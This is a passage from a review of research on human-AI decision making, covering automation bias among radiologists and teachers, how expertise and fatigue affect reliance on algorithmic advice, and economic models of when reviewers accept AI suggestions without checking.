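The first term is the squared error of a straight-line formula that uses only the expert's judgement, and the term on the right is the squared error of any algorithm $f$ in the class. The formula's squared error is therefore lower than that of every such algorithm by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus an allowance of $2\alpha$ for groups that the algorithms can still tell apart slightly. Where the expert's judgement is uninformative, $\beta_k$ is zero and the judgement drops out of the formula.

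They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But in the 148 cases (29.6%) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who did not have one. They also missed between 7% and 27% of the real collapses in that group, so whether they did better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Because they saw only the X-ray, any advantage came from skill at reading the image, not from information the algorithms lacked. Five other radiologists decided the correct diagnoses by majority vote, which may have slightly favoured the human readers.

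*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the emergency patients. Simple decision trees could not separate patients within any of seven groups, but the physicians' decisions still correlated with the outcome. Adding those decisions to the predictions cut the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, and with 724 test patients a difference of that size could be chance. The physicians' information seems to matter most for a minority of patients. A rule that consulted physicians on only one of the seven groups would have admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, down from 77%, and 97.4% of those who did, below the guideline target of 99%.

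*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that an ideal reasoner, who gives the person's information and the AI's the weight each deserves, never does worse with the AI. The gain shrinks as the person becomes more expert or as the two share more information. Suppose the person's and the machine's estimates each have an error variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated. Combining the estimates halves the variance to 0.5. If the person is an expert with a variance of 0.25, the same machine lowers it only to 0.2. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, add that some strategies guarantee an improvement when the machine's errors are negatively correlated with the person's.

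People use much less of the available information than an ideal reasoner would. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the useful information in a task was captured by people's answers and by an AI's predictions. People working alone captured about 15%, the AI about 65%, and people who had seen the AI's predictions about 30%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes accounting for people's private information by treating their unaided decisions as a summary of whatever they know. This works only if the employer has collected those decisions before introducing the machine.

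### Experience and reliance on advice

If skill is partly the ability to see that a suggestion is wrong, more experienced people should follow fewer wrong suggestions. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports this, though its groups were small (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). The very experienced readers had more than 15 years' practice on average.

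| Readers | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Pull of suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The last column gives the experimenters' own measure of bias towards a category more suspicious than the true one. Inexperienced readers were the most biased on this measure too.

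The three groups perform almost equally well when the suggestion is right, which makes it hard to infer skill from records of assisted work. Suppose an employer thinks a reader is equally likely to be inexperienced or very experienced. One correct answer alongside a correct suggestion moves the odds only to 51 to 49 in favour of experience, because very experienced readers are right 82.3% of the time in such cases and inexperienced readers 79.7%. One correct answer against a wrong suggestion moves the odds to about 70 to 30. In knowledge tracing terms, good advice raises the chance of a correct guess so much that a correct answer is weak evidence of skill. As the machine improves, the record will contain fewer wrong suggestions, which are the more informative cases.

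The experiment does not show how each group would have scored without suggestions, because every scan came with one. The very experienced readers may have deferred less, or they may have been better at reading the 12 scans with wrong suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* can separate these explanations, because its readers worked both with and without the AI. The AI's false marks did not change the ratings of its very experienced readers. Its three inexperienced readers, who had at most a year of neuroradiology experience, recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. They also benefited most from the AI. The share of aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the more experienced readers had little room to improve.

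Beginners do not always accept a machine's suggestions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents, each with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, read 223 breasts alone and then again four weeks later with a commercial AI system. The residents changed their category in 9.7% of readings. Of the cases that two experts had classed as suspicious, the residents also classed 72.0% as suspicious without the AI and 82.3% with it. They could see their earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes, and no group read the scans twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Still, the contrast with Dratsch suggests that whether a system gives its suggestion before or after the person has answered can matter as much as experience.

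The Dratsch experiment suggests that expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but an experiment with teachers appears to suggest the opposite. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade of 5 out of 10 on a piece of student work. Some saw work that deserved 8, so the grade was harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was lenient. A randomly chosen label attributed the grade to a human colleague or to an AI grader. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so anyone could work out the fair grade.

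When the grade was harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if the grade was labelled as human and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI. Keeping the harsh grade of 5 would have left a gap of 3 points, so the teachers removed roughly half of the error under either label. The plain averages differ by about 14%, but after adjusting for differences between teachers and places, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was lenient, the label made no clear difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

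The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was largest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who rated themselves highly on technology (0.49) and those who taught humanities (0.53). It was small, and could be zero, for older teachers, those with only a first degree and those less confident with technology. Years of teaching made no significant difference. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. The results suggest that education and technical confidence gave no visible protection against the effect, but it is less certain that they increased it.

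The two experiments are more consistent than they first seem. Radiologists needed skill to notice that a suggestion was wrong, and the more experienced had more of it. Teachers needed almost none, because the checklist gave them the answer, but they differed in their willingness to overrule the grade. Without such a checklist, teachers would need both skill and this willingness, and the teacher experiment does not show how the two would combine.

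### Why years, credentials and confidence are poor measures of skill

Employers rarely test skill directly, and instead rely on years worked, qualifications or a person's own confidence. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring et al., 2024) is the largest attempt to check whether such measures predict who benefits from AI. It analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays for 15 conditions, with and without AI. It measured each reader's error as the distance between the probability the reader gave and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

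The effect of the AI ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points for one radiologist to a loss of 1.3 for another. When the analysts split the readers by how much the AI had actually helped them, the top half gained 0.47 points on average and the bottom half lost 0.36. They then tried to predict the benefit from whether a reader had more than six years' experience, specialised in the chest, or had used AI tools before. The readers predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09.

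Skill did not reliably predict gains from AI either. Yu, Moehring and colleagues found no reliable sign that weaker readers gain most, although this would be expected and the theory of the ideal reasoner predicts it. They also showed how easily a false relationship can appear. Suppose a group of radiologists are equally good and the AI has no effect. Some will do badly on the unaided scans by chance, and will probably do better next time. If the analyst calculates gain as unaided error minus aided error, these readers will seem to have benefited, because unaided error is used to measure both skill and gain. When Yu, Moehring and colleagues computed skill and gain from the same scans, each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.31 points of extra gain, a highly significant result. When they used separate scans for each, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero.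 Studies that report the largest gains for the weakest readers need checking for this artefact.

The AI's own accuracy on the case did matter. Larger AI errors were associated with smaller gains or with losses, both across all conditions combined and in half of them individually. A radiologist's benefit therefore depends on which cases arrive and how she uses the advice, as well as on how well she reads scans.

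Later evidence is too mixed to support simple rules. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, at first found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians. After adjusting for the type of scan, it found that juniors using AI did worse than seniors using AI. This result compares the groups' accuracy with AI, not how much they gained from it. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant gain from AI for juniors or seniors. Training in the use of AI is also an uncertain safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

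The stand-ins fail for ordinary reasons. Years worked measure exposure, and people learn from exposure only when they find out whether they were right. A radiologist who never hears about the cancers she missed can repeat the same mistake for twenty years. A degree certifies what someone knew when they earned it, often in a different subject from the task. Confidence in technology is a belief about oneself, and in the Greek experiment the median teacher chose 4 on a scale that ended at 5, so the question could hardly distinguish between teachers in the upper half.

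A short test on real cases would be more informative than any of these. It should include cases without advice, to measure skill, and cases with wrong advice, to measure whether people still use that skill when the advice is wrong. The results would hold only for the kinds of case tested, and only for a while.

### Skill that changes with assistance

Tests go out of date partly because assistance changes the person being tested. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspicious spots on the video helps while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

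Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, 795 from before their centres introduced it and 648 from afterwards. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All the doctors were experienced, so the result does not concern beginners who had never learned the skill.

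The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to periods with or without the software, so other changes between the periods could have contributed to the result, including changes in the mix of patients, the doctors' workload or how centres chose which procedures to do without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal from a single study that is open to confounding, and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Following a group of doctors who never used the software over the same months would have removed much of the doubt.

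Even if the fall is real, it may not be a loss of knowledge. A detection rate depends on both what doctors can recognise and how thoroughly they search, and doctors used to a marker on the screen may search less actively when it is missing. Search habits should recover within days or weeks of working without the software, and lost skill would probably take longer, but the study did not separate the two. Knowledge tracing could represent either by adding a probability $F$ that a person loses a skill between one case and the next, but estimating $F$ would require data from regular unaided work, which assistance tends to remove.

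Assistance can also help people learn. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses which features of a case a person considers, such as which tests a doctor orders. The person then decides, using an understanding of those features that is less accurate than the algorithm's but improves with use. The algorithm can show features the person already interprets well, which leads to better decisions now, or more informative ones that the person still misreads, which leads to better decisions later.

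Suppose a doctor can consider one test per patient. She understands test A, which prevents 3 errors in every hundred patients. Test B would prevent only 1 until she had practised reading it on 400 patients, and 5 after that. Showing her B instead of A leads to 8 extra errors during the practice and then prevents 2 more per hundred, so it breaks even after 800 patients in total. If she will see more than that, B is the better choice from the start.

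Noti and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model is to show the same set of features throughout. The more weight the algorithm gives to future cases, or the faster the person learns, the more informative that set becomes, and the person ends up more accurate and better informed. The result applies to a simplified learner and was not tested on real people. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which studies a related model, shows that choosing features is easier when people read each one in isolation, since simple selection rules then come close to the best possible. A developer who tunes an assistant only for the accuracy of today's decisions gives future cases no weight, and in the example would keep showing the doctor test A.

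## Fatigue and changing accuracy over a working day

A radiologist who can recognise a tumour at nine in the morning still knows what it looks like at five in the afternoon, but may be less likely to spot it. A short skill test misses such changes, and so does a record averaged over months. People call most of these changes fatigue, a word that covers at least four states with different causes and remedies.

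| State | What brings it on | What relieves it | Data that can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Hours awake, short nights, the low point of the body clock | Sleep | Accuracy by hours slept, hours awake and time of day |
| Mental fatigue | Long effort on one task | A break or a different task | Accuracy by position in an unbroken session, and again after a break |
| Boredom | Too little to do | More to do, or more variety | Accuracy when the work is sparse compared with when it is busy |
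| Muscular fatigue | Force, repetition, awkward postures | Rest for the muscles | Strength, and ratings of load and posture |

These states are hard to tell apart in ordinary records because they tend to occur together. By late afternoon the radiologist has been awake for longer, has read more scans and may be bored by a long run of normal ones. Even a careful experiment can fail to separate two of them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and look out for moments when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, and have attributed it both to tasks that are too demanding and to tasks that are not demanding enough. It has still shaped working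 rules, such as the break that airport baggage screeners take every 20 to 30 minutes.

### Predicting alertness from sleep

The best-known model of sleepiness is the two-process model, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, $S$, which builds up during waking and drains away during sleep. The other is the body clock, $C$, a daily rhythm that is lowest in the small hours and highest towards evening. If $S_0$ is the pressure at the start of a period of waking or sleep and $t$ the hours since then, common estimates give

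$$S_{\text{awake}} = 1-(1-S_0)\,e^{-t/18.2}, \qquad S_{\text{asleep}} = S_0\,e^{-t/4.2}.$$

Alertness depends on the difference $C - S$. This explains why people who stay up all night often feel better at ten in the morning than at five, although they have been awake for longer. Their sleep pressure, $S$, has risen a little, but the alerting effect of the body clock, $C$, has risen more.

Suppose a radiologist sleeps from eleven at night until seven. Her sleep pressure rises each day from about 0.09 on waking to 0.62 at bedtime, and is 0.42 at three in the afternoon. If she wakes at four one night, she starts the day at 0.19. By three that afternoon her sleep pressure is 0.56, which she would normally reach at eight in the evening.

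Later models include Åkerstedt and Folkard's, which added the grogginess that follows waking, and SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), which Hursh and colleagues developed in the United States. Airlines and railways use software built on SAFTE to compare proposed rosters. When Hursh and colleagues (2006) applied the model to the work histories of American train crews, the risk of accidents attributed to human error rose as predicted effectiveness fell, but the risk of other accidents did not. The researchers estimated the crews' sleep from their duty hours.

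Evidence from radiologists only partly fits these models. In *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms*, Alshabibi (2022) analysed 133 assessments from conference workshops. Among less experienced readers, those who had slept for under six hours were worse at telling cancers from normal scans, but those who had been awake for under two hours found fewer lesions than those who had been awake for eight to ten. Sleep pressure alone would predict the opposite of the second finding, although grogginess or the body clock might explain it.

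Sleep models describe an average person, but people differ consistently in how badly sleep loss affects them, and many misjudge how impaired they are. The models also take little or no account of the work itself. They give much the same prediction for a radiologist who has read 20 scans since breakfast as for one who has read 200, if both slept equally well.

### Predicting accuracy from cases handled

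Workload-based models start from the opposite end and count cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use one to simulate the human half of a system that decides which cases to pass to a person. Accuracy first rises as the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases} w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & 0\le\rho\le\hat\rho L\\[2ex] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{\,k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}} & \rho>\hat\rho L \end{cases}$$

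Here $\rho$ is the number of cases the person has already handled and $w(\rho)$ is the chance of getting the next one right. The last column gives the values in their first example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | Number of cases in the session | 100 |
| $w_0$ | Accuracy at the start | 0.9 |
| $w_{\text{peak}}$ | Best accuracy, after warming up | 1 |
| $w_{\text{base}}$ | Accuracy towards which a tired person falls | 0.7 |
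| $\hat\rho$ | Share of the session at which accuracy peaks | 0.05 |
| $\bar\rho$ | Share of the session at which the decline is half complete | 0.375 |
| $k$ | Steepness of the decline | 0.1 |

With these values, accuracy rises from 0.90 to 1.00 over the first five cases, and the decline is half complete after 37.5 cases. After 20 cases the exponent is 0.1 × (20 − 37.5) = −1.75, so accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + 0.174), or about 0.96. Accuracy is 0.77 after 50 cases and 0.70 after 80. About three-quarters of the decline occurs between the 18th case and the 58th.

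The curve does not account for breaks. Zhang and colleagues treat recovery within a session as negligible and assume that everyone starts the next session fresh. One way to add recovery is to let a break cancel part of the accumulated workload. If a break after 50 cases cancelled half of it, accuracy would return to its level after 25 cases, 0.93. The actual fraction would have to be estimated from data on people before and after breaks.

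The timing of the peak and the decline also depends on the length of the session, because both are set as shares of it. Doubling the session to 200 cases with the same values moves the midpoint of the decline from 37.5 cases to 75. Accuracy after 50 cases is then 0.98 instead of 0.77 for the same person. Anyone using the curve therefore has to set the shares again for each shift length.

In this model, every case adds the same amount of fatigue regardless of difficulty, and a tired person is as likely to fail on an easy case as on a difficult one. There is some evidence against the second assumption. *Fatigue hits inexperienced breast radiologists more* describes an analysis of about 98,000 breast examinations by 18 radiologists. The time of day made no difference on standard mammograms, but on three-dimensional scans, radiologists with up to five years' experience asked for more follow-up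 images later in the day. One of the researchers told RSNA, in *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, that a standard mammogram has four views and a three-dimensional one has hundreds.

Only the cases that the person decides add to fatigue, which can't be true if somebody has to watch the machine handle the rest.

### Fatigue in aircraft assembly

Allemang--Trivalle, Donjat and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Fatigue in Manual and Robot-Assisted Work for Operator 5.0*, built a model with recovery for the aircraft maker Airbus. It covers the joining of two fuselage sections, in which workers place about 1,200 rivets around a ring, often in awkward postures. Robots could do some of this, but about a tenth of the tasks are out of their reach. If $F$ is a worker's fatigue between 0 and 1, then after $t$ hours on a task, or a break of $b$ hours, it becomes

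$$F_{\text{work}} = F+(1-F)\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right), \qquad F_{\text{break}} = F\,e^{-\mu b}.$$

Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues score each task's physical, mental and perceptual demands, and score each worker's resilience in the same three areas based on skill, experience, motivation and age. The rate $\lambda$ is the sum of the three differences, demand minus resilience. If a task's demands exceed a worker's resilience by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the rate is 0.4, and a fresh worker reaches a fatigue of 0.55 after two hours. The recovery rate $\mu$ is set to 1 as a placeholder, so a half-hour break then reduces fatigue to 0.33.

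Adding the three differences blurs the distinction between muscular and mental fatigue, because a worker's spare mental resilience can then offset a load that is too heavy for his back. If his total resilience exceeds the total demand, $\lambda$ becomes negative, which would mean that work reduces his fatigue.

In the simulations, replacing one person in each team of four with a robot reduced the fatigue of the others. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, because the model counts the work that robots take over but not the work of setting them up, watching them and recovering from their failures. The data were also simulated, because worker performance is a sensitive matter in Germany and Airbus was too busy after the pandemic for experiments in its plants. The model calculates the probability of an error as the team's average fatigue multiplied by an arbitrary constant.

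The workers, however, said they felt more mental fatigue when they monitored robots, and one suggested that the variety of manual work had kept it down. Figalová and colleagues (2024) similarly reported that fatigue and mental underload on a test track were more pronounced when the car drove itself. Airbus decided not to run design simulations with both robots and workers for the time being, and instead used the model to compare workforces with different shares of experienced staff.

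### Measurements on people at work

The largest field studies come from breast screening, where computers record the time of every decision. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers that readers caught did not fall significantly over runs of up to 200 women. False alarms became rarer, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman. The time spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

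*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings, estimated that sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth woman in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th and 84.8% at the 200th. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. The estimates adjust for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists, but leave out cancers that both readers missed.

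The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the English data, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women, with a plausible range from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 190 women, this amounts to about 7% fewer cancers found, with a range from 20% fewer to 3% more. In Norway, radiologists found 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the tenth woman and 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of 10%.

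Nor does a drop of this kind have to mean that readers became worse at their job. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cancers from healthy scans, written $d'$, from the threshold at which a reader decides to raise the alarm. If $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{specificity}).$$

In the Norwegian data, $d'$ was 2.83 at the tenth woman and 2.80 at the 200th. A growing reluctance to raise the alarm would therefore explain almost all of the fall in sensitivity, since a higher threshold produces both fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour this explanation. A missed cancer is just as bad for the patient whatever the cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause. A break lowers the threshold again, and a reminder of how many cancers to expect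 might do the same.

Records like these are easy to misread because the mix of cases can change during a session. In Norway, radiologists found cancer nearly twice as often in the first three women of a batch as in women after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious scans and the radiologists then read those first. They excluded these early readings from the main estimates. The English study had a stronger check, because in half of the data two experts read each list in opposite orders, and recalls fell with time for both.

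English readers could also stop when they felt tired. Long sessions may come mostly from days when readers felt fresh, and the results are weak evidence about people who have to keep going. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an earlier study of baggage screeners, which found little decline at a low or medium workload but a clear one when bags came quickly.

Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, often have less control over their hours. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a comparison of residents' first reports with the final reports on 8,062 images. On shifts of more than ten hours, major discrepancies occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier reports.

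Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) measured residents' work hour by hour at the University Hospital Basel. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* describes how they compared 117,402 reports by residents with the versions that senior radiologists had corrected. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Similarity was lower on Fridays than on any other day, falling from 0.85 at eight in the morning to 0.69 at five in the afternoon. It rose for a while after lunch, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which accuracy only declines over the day.

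The measure counts a change of wording the same as a missed fracture, and RSNA quotes Vosshenrich as saying that it cannot separate types of error. All the reports came from one hospital, and the mix of scans may have varied by hour. The senior radiologists who corrected the reports presumably tired too. If they missed more errors in the afternoon, the true decline would be steeper than the measured one.

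Time of day had a larger effect in a workshop. Alshabibi and colleagues compared 197 radiologists who read 60 mammograms, a third of which were cancer cases.

| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 a.m. | 82.74% |
| 10 a.m. to noon | 71.70% |
| 2 to 4 p.m. | 81.39% |
| 4 to 6 p.m. | 73.95% |

Each test included 40 healthy women, so the drop in specificity during the morning means about four more false alarms per reader. These data cannot show whether the same radiologist gets worse before noon, because the analysis compares readers who took the test at different hours. It adjusts for experience and specialist training but not for other differences, such as having travelled that morning. Time of day had no significant effect on finding cancers or on overall accuracy. In other work, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011) found no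 effect. The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because specificity fell during the morning in the workshops but rose during a session in both screening programmes. Time of day and time on task should therefore not be treated as interchangeable.

Whether accuracy rises or falls during a session may depend on the reader's experience. In another of Alshabibi's studies, ten radiologists read the 60 cases without a break. The experienced readers improved towards the end and the less experienced ones got worse, so an average over all ten would have hidden both changes.

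Individual records show sharper changes than any of these averages. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a data set in which 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 small photographs. Between the first hundred photographs and the second, 18 workers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. Other workers labelled the same photographs correctly, so the photographs did not cause the drop.

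Nine of the 2,571 workers, about one in 300, showed a drop of this size. If everybody were right 95% of the time throughout, chance alone would produce one or two such drops, and it would produce more among less accurate workers. A few of the nine may therefore not have declined at all. Others clearly did, but in different ways. One worker's accuracy fell to about 15% around the halfway point and then recovered, which looks more like a lapse of attention than tiredness. Nobody recorded how sleepy, tired or bored these people were.

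The simulated curve looks steep compared with these measurements. Accuracy in the first example falls by 30 points from its peak, while the fall in the screening programmes was a few points at most. Zhang and colleagues check their simulations against a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection of cancers fell by 12 points, from 78% to 66%, over 100 mammograms, with no warm-up.

### Do tired people rely more on advice?

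As the handover example showed, a machine whose accuracy stays steady can outperform a tired person, so some increase in reliance with fatigue would be sensible. Evidence of over-reliance therefore has to come from occasions when the machine's advice is wrong.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) describes an experiment in which volunteers supervised a simulated control system, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. An automated aid helped them identify and manage faults. When sleep-deprived, the volunteers checked more of the information behind the aid's advice and were less prone to complacency and automation bias. But they also did worse on a secondary task and were more likely to struggle when they had to manage without the aid.

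Time on task seems to work differently from sleep loss. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) asked people who had not lost sleep to monitor an automated system that failed only once in half an hour. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who faced the later failure had also seen the system work without fault for longer.

The two experiments may differ because people compensate when they know they are impaired. People who have been up all night almost certainly notice that they are tired, but people whose attention has drifted during 20 uneventful minutes may not notice. If so, the volunteers' extra care may not carry over to ordinary work, where people lose an hour or two of sleep night after night and tend to underestimate the effect. The volunteers also worked in a laboratory for only one night, whereas hospital or bank staff would need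 to take the same care on every late shift.

Records from real work have not settled how fatigue affects accuracy over a working day. The GitHub reviewers approved more and more of the agents' code over months, but the data include nothing about how tired they were.

The screening data suggest that how reliance changes over a session may depend on the kind of advice. If readers become more reluctant to flag cases as a session goes on, a reader with an AI tool would dismiss more of its marks late in the session and agree more often when it marks nothing. Reliance would fall for one kind of advice and rise for the other, so the overall rate of agreement could stay the same. This remains a prediction, because the English and Norwegian readers worked without such a tool. Testing it would require deliberate false marks and missing marks, both spread evenly over the session.

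## Limited attention as a cost of checking

A reviewer who studies one output closely has less time and attention for the next. Economists and some psychologists therefore model attention as a limited resource that each check draws on. On this view, someone who accepts advice unchecked may have judged that the check was not worth the attention it would take, and so may be neither careless nor biased. This fits the finding that complacency appears when people have several tasks to attend to, since attention given to one task is then taken from the others.

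### When accepting pays better than checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's suggestion and either accepts it or works out the answer alone. A right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one loses $\beta$, and working alone costs $\lambda$ in time and effort. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person working alone is right with probability $P_H$, the two choices are worth on average

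$$\text{accept: } P_{AI}\gamma-(1-P_{AI})\beta, \qquad \text{work alone: } P_H\gamma-(1-P_H)\beta-\lambda.$$

Accepting is worth at least as much whenever

$$P_{AI}\;\ge\;P_H-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}.$$

The AI can therefore be less accurate than the person, by up to $\lambda/(\gamma+\beta)$, and accepting its answer will still pay better.

Suppose Priya checks invoices. She earns £2 for each one she gets right and loses £2 for each one she gets wrong. She is right 90% of the time, her software is right 80% of the time, and she values the effort of working out an invoice at 60p. Accepting the software's suggestion is worth 0.8 × £2 − 0.2 × £2 = £1.20. Working alone is worth 0.9 × £2 − 0.1 × £2 − £0.60 = £1.00. So she accepts, and lets through an average of 20 errors per hundred invoices instead of 10. The software can be less accurate than her by a margin of 0.60 / 4 = 0.15, so she would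 accept suggestions from any software that was right at least 75% of the time.

If the stakes rose to £5 each way, the margin would shrink to 6 percentage points and she would do the work herself. The same would happen if avoiding the effort were worth only 30p to her, perhaps because she was fresh. Fatigue could therefore increase reliance without any loss of skill, by making effort feel more burdensome.

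Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but whether Priya's choice is a mistake depends on what errors cost her employer. If the firm gains only £2 from a right invoice and loses only £2 from a wrong one, avoiding ten errors per hundred invoices is worth £40 and costs £60 of effort, so accepting without checking is right for the firm too. If a wrong payment costs the firm £50, the firm would want her to check, but her pay gives her no reason to.

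The condition also shows why effort is hard to infer from behaviour. Someone who finds checking tiring and someone who thinks errors are trivial can have the same ratio $\lambda/(\gamma+\beta)$, and will then accept the same suggestions. Acceptance also depends on the person's estimate of $P_{AI}$, which earned trust would raise, as it may have done for the GitHub reviewers.

### An experiment with bonuses for independent work

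One remedy is to pay a bonus $\theta$ for each right answer that the person works out alone. The bonus cancels the effort cost exactly when $\theta = \lambda/P_H$, which for Priya is 67p. A larger bonus would make her work alone too often. At £1, she would do so unless the software was right at least 97.5% of the time, although she is right only 90% of the time herself.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or go to another screen to choose their own. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen it themselves. A third earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p if they had chosen it themselves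 and the AI had low confidence on that image.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

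Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but the gains in accuracy are doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report statistically significant differences in overall accuracy, yet each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, chance would ordinarily produce differences that large. Even the 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 with no bonus.

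The last row of the table shows people collecting the bonus for work they may not have done. Some said they chose to work alone on images where they already agreed with the AI, because it paid more. But a person who worked honestly and reached the AI's answer would leave the same record, so the 45.4% does not measure gaming alone. An employer who paid reviewers for overruling or redoing a machine's work would face the same difficulty.

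### Paying for information

Priya had two options, but real reviewers can also glance at an output, test one part of it or study all of it. Rational inattention is a theory of that wider choice. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Christopher Sims (2003) proposed a limit on the rate at which information can pass from what people observe to how they act. He measured this rate using Claude Shannon's information theory and used the limit to explain why prices and other economic quantities adjust slowly.

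Many later models replace the fixed capacity with a price per unit of information. A person starts with a probability $\mu(x)$ for each possible state of the world $x$, and the uncertainty in those beliefs is the entropy

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\log\mu(x).$$

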